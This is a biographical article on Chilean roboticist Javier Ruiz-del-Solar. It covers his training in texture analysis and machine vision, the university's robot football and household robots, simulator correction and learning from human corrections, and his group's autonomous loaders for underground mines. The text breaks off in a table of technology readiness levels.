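# Javier Ruiz-del-Solar: professional biography of a Chilean roboticist

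## Education in Valparaíso and Berlin, and a career at the Universidad de Chile

Javier Ruiz-del-Solar is a Chilean engineer who works on robots, computer vision and the automation of mining machines. He is a full professor of electrical engineering at the Universidad de Chile, in Santiago, and executive director of its Advanced Mining Technology Center (AMTC), which the university created in March 2009. He trained as an electrical engineer in Valparaíso, earned his doctorate in Berlin with a thesis on machine vision, and has taught in Santiago since March 1998.

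The Universidad de Chile's list of electrical engineering faculty, *Claustro Departamento de Ingeniería Eléctrica*, confirms Ruiz del Solar's professorship and gives his rank as *profesor titular*, or full professor. His own undated home page on the university's site and ANID's researcher profile from about 2019, *Javier Ruiz del Solar San Martín*, both mention the directorship.

ANID, the Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo, is Chile's state research agency. It replaced CONICYT, which paid for part of Ruiz-del-Solar's studies. Besides scholarships and project grants, ANID gives selected research centres "basal" funding, which is core money for several years at a time. By its own account, AC3E, a centre for electrical and electronic engineering beside his old university in Valparaíso, began with such an award in 2014.

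Most of the evidence about his early career comes from him. Two CVs he posted on the university's site, from about 2002 and about 2012, are the only sources for his grades, scholarships, student prizes and promotion dates. ANID lists the same three degrees as the CVs, probably from information he supplied.

### Valparaíso and Madrid

Ruiz-del-Solar studied at the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, a technical university in Valparaíso. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, in 1986 he got the maximum national score in mathematics in Chile's university entrance test, and the highest score of anyone the university selected for its engineering school that year. In 1990 he had the best average in the fifth year. He graduated as an electrical engineer in 1991 with an examination grade of 100%, and won the prizes for best graduating electrical engineer and best graduating student of the whole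 university.

From 1987 to 1991, according to his earlier CV, Ruiz-del-Solar was a teaching, laboratory and research assistant in the physics and electronic engineering departments, and in 1991 and 1992 he designed software and hardware for Macintosh computers at a firm in neighbouring Viña del Mar. He took a master's degree in 1992, again with a grade of 100%, on scholarships from the university and CONICYT. His thesis, *Filtrado No Lineal de Imágenes*, was on nonlinear image filtering. Filtering here means computing each point of a new image from a small neighbourhood of points in the old one, for example to remove noise. A nonlinear filter does more than take a weighted average of those points.

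A paper on image filtering also won him first place in the 1992 Latin American student competition run by the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The next year he came third with a paper on the rules that keep computers on a shared cable from transmitting at the same time.

The Universidad de Chile's list of Ruiz-del-Solar's publications up to 2002, *A. International Journal Papers*, includes a 1991 conference paper, written with J. Hernandez, on software for controlling robot arms. He worked almost entirely on images between that paper and the next listed publication about a robot, which came ten years later and described a mobile robot steered over the internet.

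From January to April 1993 he was in Madrid, taking a specialist course in electronic systems design at the Universidad Politécnica on a Spanish fellowship. He then went directly to Germany.

### Berlin and the analysis of textures

In April 1993 Ruiz-del-Solar became a visiting researcher in the pattern recognition department of Fraunhofer IPK, a Berlin institute for production technology. He left after August to study German for six months at the Goethe-Institut in Mannheim, then returned in April 1994 and stayed until February 1998. The DAAD, Germany's academic exchange service, supported his doctoral studies at the Technical University of Berlin from September 1993 to September 1997. The university awarded him the doctorate in 1997 with the grade *sehr gut* (very good). The abstract of a workshop talk, *TEXSOM* (Ruiz-del-Solar, 1997), provides evidence of the Fraunhofer post outside the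 CVs, since it gives the institute as his address.

Ruiz-del-Solar lists his thesis in *Publications of Javier Ruiz-del-Solar* as *Biologisch basierte Verfahren zur Objekterkennung und Texturanalyse* ("biologically based methods for object recognition and texture analysis"). It was also published as a book. He names no supervisor in his CVs or publication lists. The papers he wrote alongside the thesis develop the idea that an engineer can use the first steps of animal vision to build inspection systems, and can let a neural network learn those steps from examples instead of setting them by hand.

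In this field, texture means a surface pattern such as wood grain or the weave of cloth. It mattered to a production institute because manufacturers were increasingly using cameras to check surface quality, as Nickolay and Wieland (1992) noted in *Texturanalyse an leicht gekrümmten Oberflächen*, a Fraunhofer IPK study of how well methods devised for flat surfaces worked on slightly curved ones. Nickolay later wrote a paper with Ruiz-del-Solar on automatically finding the joints between pipe sections during sewer inspection. Sewers were Ruiz-del-Solar's first application, and in 1995 and 1996 he published several papers with Mario Köppen on neural networks that divide video images of sewage pipes into regions.

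Dividing a picture into regions, or segmentation, is easy when the regions differ in brightness or colour. Two textures may have the same average brightness and differ only in the spacing and direction of their lines. A program therefore has to measure which spacings and directions occur, and also where in the picture they occur. Engineers call this joint spatial and spatial-frequency analysis, and the usual tool for it in the 1990s was the Gabor filter: a short stretch of wave that fades out towards its edges. In its simplest form its value at a point (x, y) is

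exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πfx)

where f sets how closely the waves follow each other and σ how large a patch the filter covers. Laid over a patch of the image, the filter responds strongly if the patch contains stripes of about the same spacing and direction. Turning the filter makes it sensitive to another direction. Many cells in the part of the brain that first processes vision behave in much this way, which is why Farrokhnia (1990), in *Multi-Channel Filtering Techniques for Texture Segmentation and Surface Quality Inspection*, called the approach biologically motivated.

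Choosing the filters is difficult. Even six directions and five spacings produce thirty filters, each of which the computer must apply to the whole image, and most may be useless for the texture in question. Farrokhnia started with a fixed bank and selected the filters that together reproduced the image with the least squared error. Ruiz-del-Solar presented a different system, TEXSOM, at the 1997 workshop and published it in full in 1998. Instead of starting with a fixed bank, TEXSOM uses a neural network to generate the filters from sample images.

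The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen invented the network. In an ordinary self-organising map, each unit on a grid stores one typical pattern. For each example, the program finds the unit whose pattern matches best, then adjusts the patterns of that unit and its neighbours slightly towards the example. After many examples, the stored patterns represent the kinds that occur in the data, with similar ones side by side on the grid.

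Kohonen's later version, the adaptive-subspace self-organising map (ASSOM), stores a few basic patterns in each unit, commonly two, and allows any mixture of them. For an image patch p and a unit with basic patterns b₁ and b₂ (perpendicular and of length one), the match is (b₁·p)² + (b₂·p)², which measures how much of the patch the two patterns can reproduce together. Training uses groups of patches that differ by a small shift. The program finds the unit with the highest total match for the group and turns its basic patterns, and those of its neighbours, towards the patches. Matching a stripe wherever it falls requires two wave patterns a quarter of a wave apart, so the units come to resemble pairs of Gabor filters. TEXSOM could use this network or a supervised variant.

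The filters produce a rough division of the image. TEXSOM then cleans it up with a median filter, which removes isolated specks by giving each point the middle value of its neighbourhood. It also applies the watershed transformation, which treats the image as a landscape, floods it from the low points and draws a border wherever two pools meet. Ruiz-del-Solar also proposed using the system to find defects, since a flaw interrupts the pattern around it and changes the filters' response. The 1998 abstract does not quantify the gain in quality, though the advantage it describes in the choice of filters follows from the design.

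His work on object recognition, the other half of the thesis title, also borrowed from biology. In 1997, with C. Nowack and B. Schneider, he described VIPOL, a "virtual polar-logarithmic sensor". The retina resolves fine detail at its centre and only coarse detail towards the edge. A program can imitate this by resampling an ordinary picture so that a point at distance r and angle θ from the centre moves to (log r, θ). If an object at the centre doubles in size, every point on it moves by log 2 along the first axis, and if the object turns, every point moves equally along the second. A recogniser then has to handle only shifts, which are much easier than changes of size and orientation.

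### Santiago: ranks, posts and students

Ruiz-del-Solar joined the Universidad de Chile as an assistant professor in March 1998. A one-year fellowship from Fundación Andes, under a programme for placing Chilean scientists, funded a project on the visual inspection of textured surfaces and let him continue his earlier research. He also kept up his connection with Berlin, and lists sixteen visits to Fraunhofer IPK between July 1998 and July 2005.

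His early students worked on the weak points of the Berlin research. The ASSOM learns its filters, but someone still has to decide beforehand how many to use and how the grid connects them. He and Daniel Kottow, whose master's thesis he supervised, replaced the fixed grid with networks that add units as they learn. Ruiz-del-Solar and Kottow's *Bio-inspired Texture Segmentation Architectures* (2000) describes three of these networks. In *Neural-based architectures for the segmentation of textures* (2000), they observed that almost every recognition system, not only those for textures, depends on a good choice of the features it measures, and that researchers still made that choice mostly by hand.

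He became associate professor in May 2005 and full professor in 2011. By then he had gathered several posts in the faculty:

| Post | From |
|---|---|
| Director, Electrotechnology Laboratory | October 2001 |
| Director, Robotics Laboratory, and leader of the university's robot football teams | January 2003 |
| Member, Engineering School Council | March 2003 |
| Chairman of graduate studies, Department of Electrical Engineering | May 2005 |
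| Director, AMTC | 2009 |

All five were current when he last revised the longer CV, in about 2012. Neither that CV nor the ANID profile records whether or when he gave up the departmental ones.

His stated interests changed as his posts did. In about 2002 he listed biometric systems and face recognition first and robotics last. Ten years later robotics was first, and by about 2019 the ANID profile listed mobile robotics, then mining technology, and did not include texture.

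His ANID profile lists him as supervisor of 16 doctoral theses, 14 master's theses and 69 engineering theses, the final projects that Chilean students write for the professional title of engineer. The engineering theses date from 1999 to 2018, an average of between three and four a year. One of the master's theses was still due to be defended in April 2019. The profile does not separate theses he supervised alone from those he co-supervised.

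The doctorates came later, beginning in 2007 with Juan Cristóbal Zagal's on robot simulation, and four students finished in 2011. Fifteen of the sixteen took their degrees at the Universidad de Chile; the other was a neuroscientist at the Universidad de Valparaíso who studied how prior knowledge affects the way people look at still images. Most of the theses concern robots and their vision, but others cover the movement of living cells, a brain–computer interface and face recognition from thermal images. Several of these students went on to academic posts in Chile. When ANID compiled the profile, Zagal taught mechanical engineering at the Universidad de Chile, Rodrigo Verschae was an associate professor at the Universidad de O'Higgins, and Patricio Loncomilla and Mauricio Correa were researchers at the AMTC.

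These totals are probably too low by now. The computer science bibliography dblp lists papers by Javier Ruiz-del-Solar for every year from 2019 to 2025. Many have co-authors who are not on the ANID list of graduates, though co-authorship does not show that he supervised them.

The Chilean Academy of Sciences included him in its *Ciencia de Frontera* programme from 2004 to 2006 in recognition of his work as an active and independent researcher. In 2007 he received the university's prize for best undergraduate teaching. Most of his other honours from those years came from the IEEE and RoboCup, the international robot competition. The latest honours in the longer CV are two IEEE lectureships for 2008 and 2009, and the ANID profile lists no later prizes.

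## Robot competitions, service robots and learning from people

Ruiz-del-Solar came to robotics largely through a student contest. In November 2002 he organised the first IEEE Latin American student robotics contest at the Universidad de Chile's engineering faculty in Santiago, and two months later he became director of the university's Robotics Laboratory. Ruiz-del-Solar, Zagal and colleagues wrote in *UChile1 Team Description Paper*, their application to play at RoboCup in 2003, that his research group existed because of the contest.

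### The student contest and the case for competitions

Thirty teams from Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Chile entered. Contreras (2002) described the rules in *Estudiantes crean sus propios robots para competir en carreras de obstáculos*, an article in the newspaper La Tercera. In the open class, robots of any design had to cross a small football pitch on legs, getting past barriers, holes, boxes and walls. In the Lego class, every team built the same model, and the robots had 15 minutes to find and disarm "mines" made of small pieces of metal. Most entrants were in the fifth or sixth year of an engineering degree. First prize was an expenses-paid stay at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

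At the first Latin American robotics contest, a six-legged robot from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile won the open class and a team from a Buenos Aires school won with Lego, according to *Ingenio y entusiasmo en Primer concurso latinoamericano de robótica*, a report in the Universidad de Chile's faculty magazine. Ruiz-del-Solar told the magazine that he wanted a national and a Latin American contest every year. The Universidad de Chile reported that its new robot football team gave a display at the national contest in August 2003, where the winners earned places at the next Latin American contest, in Brazil.

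The contest moved from Ruiz-del-Solar's university to Brazil in 2003, Mexico in 2004 and Brazil again in 2005, when the organisers began holding it together with a Latin American RoboCup tournament. By 2010 seven countries had national contests, according to the IEEE Latin American Robotics Council's *Latin American Robotics Council Activities (2002-2017)*. Ruiz-del-Solar founded that council, and his longer CV lists him as its chairman from 2003. The IEEE gave him an achievement award the same year for creating the competition.

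He argued for contests in a 2003 paper, *How Contests Can Foster the Research Activities on Robotics in Developing Countries*, which used Chile as its case study. The index rankdblp lists it among that year's RoboCup symposium papers. In the RoboCup application, he and his students wrote that contests had drawn students into the field and helped to start research. They also thought a South American team would spread robot football on a continent where football is by far the most popular sport.

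*Robotics research in Chile* (Ruiz-del-Solar, Vallejos and colleagues, 2016) lists some of the obstacles to robotics in a developing country: little research money, little trust from local companies and the government, and few qualified researchers. Competitions can get around some of these obstacles because students do much of the work, teams can buy ready-made robots, and matches against foreign teams test the work without a local company having to take a risk on it.

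Chile is a single case, though, and the account of it comes from Ruiz-del-Solar, who ran the contests. The 2002 contest is directly linked to the research group, but it is harder to say how much of the later research depended on competing, since there is no similar university without contests to compare. The contests also did not close the gap with richer regions. Latin America is still underrepresented at ICRA, the largest annual robotics conference, partly because of travel costs and visa restrictions, as Ruiz-del-Solar, Godoy and colleagues wrote in *IEEE RAS ICRA 2025 LA@Chile Satellite Event* (2025), an article about bringing part of the conference to Chile.

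### Robot football

The university's first RoboCup team, UChile1, played in the four-legged league, where every team used Sony's dog-shaped AIBO robot. Teams therefore competed on software, and the AIBO's modest camera, processor and memory limited what that software could do.

Fifteen undergraduate and graduate students started the team. One group collected the rules and other teams' published code, another built a pitch, and a third bought the robots, all within about 25 days. Five groups then wrote the software in parallel until March 2003, meeting every two days and working through the holidays. After that they mostly played matches.

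Their program first had to find the ball. It used a look-up table to assign each pixel of the camera image to one of the colours used on the pitch. The table had 64 levels for each of three colour channels, or 262,144 entries, and took about 15 minutes to fill from sample photographs. The program then joined neighbouring pixels of the same colour into regions and applied rules to decide whether a region was the ball, a goal or one of the coloured beacons around the pitch.

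The team chose and tuned those rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of candidate solutions and makes the next population by combining and randomly altering the better ones. Zagal, Ruiz-del-Solar, Pablo Guerrero and Rodrigo Palma Amestoy presented their method at the 2003 RoboCup symposium.

The goalkeeper acted as coordinator and assigned each player a region of the pitch. The robot nearest the ball could ignore it because the ball was in another player's region, so the goalkeeper's program looked for such conflicts and reassigned the regions.

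Guerrero, a member of that first team, later worked with Ruiz-del-Solar on uncertainty. A football robot sees only part of the pitch, its feet slip, and it must estimate its position from the landmarks it can see. Guerrero's 2011 doctoral thesis was on handling this uncertainty with probabilities in real time. That year, the two men and three co-authors published a control system for two-legged robots that included active vision, in which the robot chooses where to look.

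The group competed at every RoboCup from 2003 and added the humanoid and household leagues in 2007, according to *UChile RoadRunners 2009 Team Description Paper* (2009). In 2008 it joined the Standard Platform League, where teams again all use one model of robot (Yáñez, Leottau and colleagues, *UChile Robotics Team Team Description Paper*, 2013). By about 2015 the laboratory owned seven NAO humanoids.

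Ruiz-del-Solar also helped to run RoboCup. He organised the four-legged league at the 2007 world competition in Atlanta, joined the household league's technical committee in 2008, and chaired the Chilean RoboCup committee from that year. He was a chair of the RoboCup symposium in Singapore in 2010. He also led the Chilean chapter of the IEEE's robotics society in 2008 and 2009.

### Correcting a simulator from real trials

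A faster team usually wins, so the laboratory wanted its AIBOs to walk faster. A robot can learn to walk by trying out many gaits, which is slow on a real robot but quick in a simulator. However, a gait that works in a simulator often fails on the real robot because the simulated friction, masses or motors are slightly wrong, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

*UCHILSIM* (Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2005) described a simulator that could reduce its own errors. The simulator modelled the AIBO as a set of rigid bodies with joints and motors, calculated collisions and friction, and drew the scene, including the view from the robot's camera. The team could run its whole football program in the simulator, which could simulate two robots realistically on a desktop computer of the time.

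They called their learning method Back to Reality. It alternates three processes:

1. The robot's controller learns in the simulator.
2. The controller learns on the real robot.
3. The simulator changes its own settings so that the same controllers score alike in both places.

For the third process, the experimenters run several controllers in both places and write down the scores. If F_real is the list of real scores and F_sim(p) the list from a simulator with settings p, the program looks for the p that minimises

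‖F_real − F_sim(p)‖

which is the overall size of the differences. The method needs only one score per trial, such as walking speed, and no detailed record of how each leg moved.

In the walking experiment, 20 numbers described a gait, including the shape of the loop each foot traces and the share of time it spends in the air. Another 12 described the simulator, including the masses of the robot's parts, the friction of the carpet and the strength of the motors. A genetic algorithm started with a gait the team had tuned by hand and searched for faster ones in the simulator, scoring each by its speed over a 20-second trial. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar compared the simulated and real performance of the ten best gaits, then ran a second genetic search over the simulator's settings, which cut the measured mismatch to 2 cm/s.

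They then improved the best gait on the real robot by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The rule that selects an action in each situation is the policy. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and J(θ) for the reward it earns on average, the kind they used, policy-gradient learning, repeats the step

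θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ) is the direction in which reward rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. The robot has no formula for J, so it estimates the direction by trying small variations of the gait and timing them. Finally, the improved gait went back into the corrected simulator for another genetic search.

| Stage of learning | Best speed on the real AIBO |
|---|---|
| Genetic search in the original simulator | 20 cm/s |
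| Reinforcement learning on the robot | 23.5 cm/s |
| Genetic search in the corrected simulator | 24.7 cm/s |

The robot ended up almost a quarter faster than after the first search. About three quarters of that gain came from learning on the real robot, and returning to the corrected simulator for a last search added 1.2 cm/s, or 5%. Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar did not also run the last search in the uncorrected simulator, so it is unclear how much of the 5% came from the correction and how much from searching longer. They also warned against comparing their speeds with other teams', since the rest of the control software also affects speed.

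In a second experiment, the AIBO learned to kick from scratch, and its kicks were about as good as the best in the league. In *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics*, Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar (2007) presented both experiments as tests of the general method and stressed that the differences in score were the only feedback the simulator received.

Because the method uses so little feedback, it is easy to apply, but it can also produce wrong parameters that still give the right speed. For example, too much friction can offset too strong a motor. The search could even change gravity. A simulator corrected on walking may therefore be accurate for similar gaits but wrong for other movements.

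UCHILSIM won the RoboCup Engineering Challenge Award in 2004. Zagal developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Embodied Robot Simulation*, and later researchers on the reality gap cited their work as an early way to improve a simulator automatically.

### Bender and the household league

RoboCup@Home is RoboCup's league for service robots, which have to find their way around rooms, recognise and follow people, and find and handle objects. Unlike football robots, which deal only with things of known colour and size, household robots encounter strangers and unfamiliar objects in changing light. According to the Universidad de Chile's *Laboratorio de Robótica*, the university's entry was Bender, which the laboratory built itself.

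Ruiz-del-Solar already had people working on those problems, and three of them were among the eight authors of the main paper on Bender, published in 2012:

- **Rodrigo Verschae** worked with him on detecting faces and objects. They trained cascades of classifiers, in which a quick test discards most of the image and slower tests examine only what remains. A robot with a small computer can then look for faces in live video.
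- **Patricio Loncomilla** worked on recognising objects from local features, small distinctive patches that a program can find again when the object has moved or turned. He and Ruiz-del-Solar also used such features as landmarks, so that a robot could map a place and locate itself in it.
- **Mauricio Correa** worked on robust vision for humanoid robots. With Gabriel Hermosilla, Verschae and Ruiz-del-Solar he combined ordinary and thermal cameras to find and identify people in homes. He also built virtual environments for testing face recognition under changing conditions.

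The team won the league's innovation award in 2007 and 2008, both times for "outstanding technical and scientific achievements as well as applicable solutions". The citation didn't include any particular ability of the robot, Bender, so the awards are not evidence that it could do housework unaided.

Bender also gave talks to schoolchildren. *Robotics-Centered Outreach Activities* (Ruiz del Solar, 2010) describes using social robots as keynote speakers, along with robotics courses for children and the competitions, to attract students to electrical engineering. More than 3,000 children took part in these activities, but the number who later chose engineering would be a better measure of whether the activities achieved their purpose.

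Later work gave Bender an episodic memory, a store of specific past events that it could use when interacting with people. The laboratory then worked with Pepper, a commercial humanoid, which carried a computer in a backpack to run neural networks for recognising objects. Ruiz-del-Solar was also interested in the competition as a way to measure progress. In 2015 he published an analysis of the household league's results with Luca Iocchi, Dirk Holz and others. It is one of several papers on the league listed in UChile Robotics' *International Publications*.

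### Teaching a robot by correcting it

The walking experiment started from a good gait, but a robot that starts with no skill may need a great many trials of reinforcement learning, because the reward measures how well it did, not what it should have done instead. A person watching can often see at once that the robot should have turned more sharply or pushed less hard.

Carlos Celemin, who completed his doctorate under Ruiz-del-Solar in 2018, worked with him and Leonardo Leottau on teaching humanoid robots to dribble a ball. He later built COACH ("corrective advice communicated by humans"), a method that lets robots learn from people's corrections. It is for actions that vary continuously, such as a speed or a steering angle. Users need not be experts and say only "more" or "less", as Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar explained in *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies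 Based on Corrective Feedback*.

For each part of the action the program records a signal h, which is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no advice. It multiplies h by a fixed size e to obtain the correction, as *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) sets out. The basic policy computes its action a from features φ(s), which are numbers describing the situation s, and adjustable weights θ:

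a = θ · φ(s)

After each piece of advice the weights change by

Δθ = α(s) · h · e · φ(s)

where α(s) is the learning rate. Take the simplest case, a single feature equal to 1. The robot chooses an action of 0.4 and the person says "more". If the correction h · e is +0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, the action changes by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the next time the robot is in that situation it chooses 0.5. The change also affects other situations with similar features, so the person does not have to correct every one separately.

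COACH sets the learning rate from the person's earlier advice. It predicts the advice H(s) that the person will give in a situation, and after each correction h it changes the prediction by β(h − H(s)), again with a single feature equal to 1. In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019), the learning rate is the absolute value of H(s) plus a small constant. Suppose β is 0.3 and H starts at 0. One "more" raises H to 0.3 and a second raises it to 0.51. If the person then says "less", H drops to about 0.06. The steps grow when advice repeats in one direction, which suggests that the action is far off, and shrink when the advice changes direction, because the action is then probably close. COACH must also work out which recent action a remark refers to, because people take a moment to react.

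Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar tested COACH on four standard learning problems. According to the abstract of Celemin's article, they compared it with classical reinforcement learning, other methods of learning from people, and people who tried to control the system directly. COACH did better than some of the reinforcement learners and some programs that learn from a person's ratings. People could also train it to perform well at tasks they could not do themselves by remote control, because it is easier, for example, to see which way a pole is falling than to keep it balanced by hand.

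The comparison with reinforcement learning is not quite equal, because COACH receives information that the other program has to discover. The result is still useful in practice, since a robot can learn from fewer trials when someone is available who can recognise mistakes. COACH gets little useful feedback if nobody can tell which way an action should change, as may happen with a robot that has many joints moving together.

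The original method also required someone to choose suitable features, and researchers had tried it only where a few numbers described the situation. Celemin, Ruiz-del-Solar, Rodrigo Pérez-Dattari and Jens Kober replaced the features with a neural network in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018). For camera images, they first trained part of the network to compress each picture into a short description, then used a person's corrections to train the rest. This version, D-COACH, needed fewer time steps than DDPG, a widely used reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and also worked on real robots. Celemin and other colleagues also combined the two approaches, using a person's corrections to guide a reinforcement learner's search.

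Neural networks usually learn better if they can replay old examples, but an old correction may no longer be right. In the example above, "more" at 0.4 pointed towards 0.9. If the best action is 1.0 and the robot has since learned it, replaying the old correction pulls the robot back towards 0.9. Keeping only recent corrections avoids this, but the network then fits the latest attempts too closely and learns less efficiently.

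A later variant, BD-COACH, learns to predict the person's feedback on the robot's current action, so it can keep using old experience. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) used BD-COACH as a baseline for CLIC, a newer method of learning from corrections.

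## Autonomous loaders for underground mines

While Ruiz-del-Solar's students were teaching humanoid robots to dribble, his colleagues at the AMTC were automating the load-haul-dump machine (LHD), a low four-wheeled loader with a hinge in the middle and a bucket at the front. An LHD drives into a heap of blasted rock, scoops up several tonnes, carries them through the tunnels and tips them into a truck, a crusher or a shaft. A mine's output depends directly on how quickly its LHDs repeat this cycle.

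The operators work in some of the most dangerous parts of the mine. In block caving, miners undercut the ore so that it collapses under its own weight, and LHDs collect the broken rock from openings below called draw points. Rock sometimes jams above a draw point and can fall without warning. In sublevel stoping, blasting leaves a large open cavern, and the operator steers the LHD into it by radio from outside, with a poor view of the bucket.

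Engineers automated the driving first. Tunnels block satellite signals, but a vehicle can drive through them without knowing its exact position, as long as it keeps clear of the walls and takes the right turning at each junction. A program can therefore treat the mine as a network of junctions and passages. The worst case in Riedel's (2017) *Automatización de Operaciones Mineras Subterráneas de Mediana Mineria*, a presentation for the German LHD manufacturer GHH, was a planned section of Chile's Chuquicamata mine. Its network had 5,378 nodes and 8,760 connections, and the software planned a route in under five milliseconds.

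Scooping is harder because, as Ruiz-del-Solar (2025) explained in *The Road to the Mine of the Future*, nobody can precisely calculate the forces between bucket and rock. Moisture makes the material stick together, and in some mines a column of broken rock presses down on the pile. The operator also has to look out for boulders. It may make sense to pick up a large boulder by itself instead of filling the bucket, but if it is too large, the operator has to give up.

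Commercial semi-autonomous LHDs haul and dump by themselves, but a person loads them by remote control. The first in Chile began production work in 2004 at El Teniente, a copper mine owned by the state company Codelco. In a 2020 study of block caving, Ruiz-del-Solar and two colleagues reported that only 6 of 59 mine operations, including hauling and dumping, were fully automated anywhere in the world. Loading was one of 8 done by remote control, and people still did the other 45 manually.

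### Finding a pile and digging into it

Ruiz-del-Solar supervised Carlos Tampier's master's thesis on autonomous loading, *Carga autónoma y su inserción en un modelo integral de operación subterránea* (2018). *Autonomous loading system for load-haul-dump (LHD) machines used in underground mining* (Tampier Cotoras, 2021), written with Mauricio Mascaró and Ruiz-del-Solar, describes a complete system that finds the pile, lines up the machine, drives into the rock, digs, pulls back and weighs the load.

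The LHD carried two laser scanners, each measuring distances in a single plane. As the machine approaches the ore pile, a program combines successive scans into a three-dimensional set of points. It separates the pile from the tunnel walls by the direction each part of the surface faces. A very shallow slope means there is too little ore to load, and a very steep one means a wall or a jammed draw point. The program then calculates the curve the machine will follow at its current steering angle, and corrects the angle until both sides of the machine will meet the pile.

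Next, the LHD lowers its bucket until the hydraulic pressure shows that it is touching the ground, and drives forward in first gear. To detect the collision with the rock, the program compares the speed of the wheels, v_wheel, with the speed over the ground, v_ground, which it estimates from the laser scans:

s = (v_wheel − v_ground) / v_max

Here v_max is the highest speed in a recent period. Suppose the wheels turn at 2 m/s, the machine advances at 0.8 m/s and v_max is 2 m/s. Then s is 0.6, above the group's limit of 0.5, so the program registers that the machine has hit the pile. It does the same when transmission pressure rises sharply.

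The digging method imitates experienced operators and alternates between two actions:

- **Tilt.** The accelerator stays fixed while the bucket gradually curls back through the rock.
- **Push.** The machine drives forward. If the wheels skid, it raises the arm that holds the bucket, which puts more weight on the front wheels and restores their grip. If the rock resists too strongly, it goes back to tilting.

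Digging ends when the bucket has curled back completely, the arm has risen far enough or the machine has advanced far enough. If digging takes more than 30 seconds, the system calls an operator. Other steps have similar limits. Ruiz-del-Solar calls this shared autonomy, in which the machine determines when to request help, though a supervisor can take over at any time.

The group tested the digging method for six months on an 11-tonne GHH loader in a sublevel stoping copper mine in northern Chile. The machine completed 30 loads in 81 attempts, 74 of which (91%) succeeded. In the other seven, the program registered contact with the rock before the loader had reached it. The average load filled 90% of the bucket.

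Ruiz-del-Solar also gives an average of 3.6 attempts per full bucket, but the totals of 81 attempts and 30 loads give an average of 2.7. An operator in this kind of mine usually needs two or three attempts, so the machine is about as efficient as a person if the lower figure is right, but slower if the higher one is. The group had no time in the mine to check how much the results depended on the chosen thresholds.

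### Choosing among piles in a potash mine

The system then had to work in a room-and-pillar mine, where miners leave columns of ore to hold up the roof. The broken material lies in piles of many shapes and sizes, and several may be in view at once. Cárdenas, Loncomilla and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to this setting in *Autonomous detection and loading of ore piles with load-haul-dump machines*.

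They used a 14-tonne GHH machine and added a 3D laser scanner to the two 2D ones. The program detects all the piles in real time and computes "attack poses" for each, the positions and headings from which the machine could drive into it. It compares the trajectories and selects the most feasible pile. The LHD then moves into position and digs until its bucket is full.

The tests took place over six months in the Werra potash mine in Germany. For the final comparison, the LHD attempted eight loads by itself, and an expert operator then made eight in the same part of the mine. The LHD completed seven. In the other attempt, it dug its load but raised an alarm and stopped while pulling back.

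Its average load was 11.3 tonnes, or 79% of the operator's, so the operator averaged about 14.3 tonnes. A mine using the system would need about 26% more loads to move the same tonnage. The system might still be worthwhile if it could work for more of each shift. Riedel expected longer effective shifts and emptier buckets in block caving, but labelled the analysis qualitative.

Cárdenas and colleagues concluded that the method was a suitable alternative for room-and-pillar mines. However, its 88% success rate comes from only eight trials, seven of them successful, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. A mine whose loader makes hundreds of trips a day would need a much longer trial to estimate how often an operator must step in.

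### Learning to dig in simulation

The digging rules in these field tests came from watching people. Ruiz-del-Solar's group later replaced them with reinforcement learning, which his laboratory had used to make robot dogs walk faster. Others had already tried reinforcement learning for LHDs. *Continuous control of an underground loader using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) used cameras, motion sensors and force sensors in a simulated tunnel, where it tested its controllers on 953 loading cycles.

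*Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added tests on a physical one-fifth-scale model of an LHD. The controller receives 12 observations and issues three commands. Its task is to fill the bucket without spinning the wheels, spilling material or getting stuck, and its reward has several terms. The group trained one version that issues only continuous commands and another that combines continuous values with choices from a fixed set.

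Training took place entirely in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using DDPG, the same method that had served as a baseline for D-COACH. DDPG trains a neural network to predict the future reward of each action, and adjusts the controller towards actions with higher predictions. Simulating every stone in the pile would make each trial slow, so the group instead calculated the resistance of the whole pile with the fundamental equation of earth-moving mechanics, which in its usual form is

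F = w (ρ g d² N₁ + c d N₂ + q d N₃)

F is the force on a blade of width w at depth d. The first term comes from the weight of the material, which depends on its density ρ and gravity g; the second from its cohesion c; and the third from any pressure q on its surface. The factors N₁, N₂ and N₃ depend on friction and on the angles of the blade and the pile.

The group compared the learned controllers on the model LHD with Tampier's hand-written rules and with a person driving by remote control. According to the master's thesis behind the work, *Excavación autónoma con LHD utilizando aprendizaje reforzado profundo*, the learned controller matched or outperformed the rules and the driver in the amount loaded and in wheel skidding. It also coped with measurement errors, including errors in the slope of the pile, and with changes in rock size.

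This is a good result for a controller that had never been used on real material before the test. It is less clear whether the result would carry over to a full-sized LHD, partly because the terms of the equation scale differently. If every length becomes five times larger, the weight term grows 125-fold but the cohesion term only 25-fold, so the same material resists the bucket differently. Retraining with full-size values would correct for that, provided the equation describes real blasted rock well enough.

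A year later, Ruiz-del-Solar himself thought it "highly unlikely" that a simulator could accurately reproduce the forces between bucket and rock, and concluded that engineers have to develop a digging method in real conditions. The model tests show that a crude simulation can be enough for a small pile, but a trial in a mine would show whether he was too pessimistic.

### From prototype to product

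Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in routine operation. Ruiz del Solar's *Tecnología para la minería hecha en Chile* (2019), a set of slides, used them to present the history of the LHD project:

| Year | TRL | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | Navigation: proof of concept |
| 2015 | 4 | Loading: first laboratory validation |
| 2015 | | Spin-off company |
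| 2016 | 5 | Loading: proof of concept |
| 2017 | 6 | Navigation: field tests |
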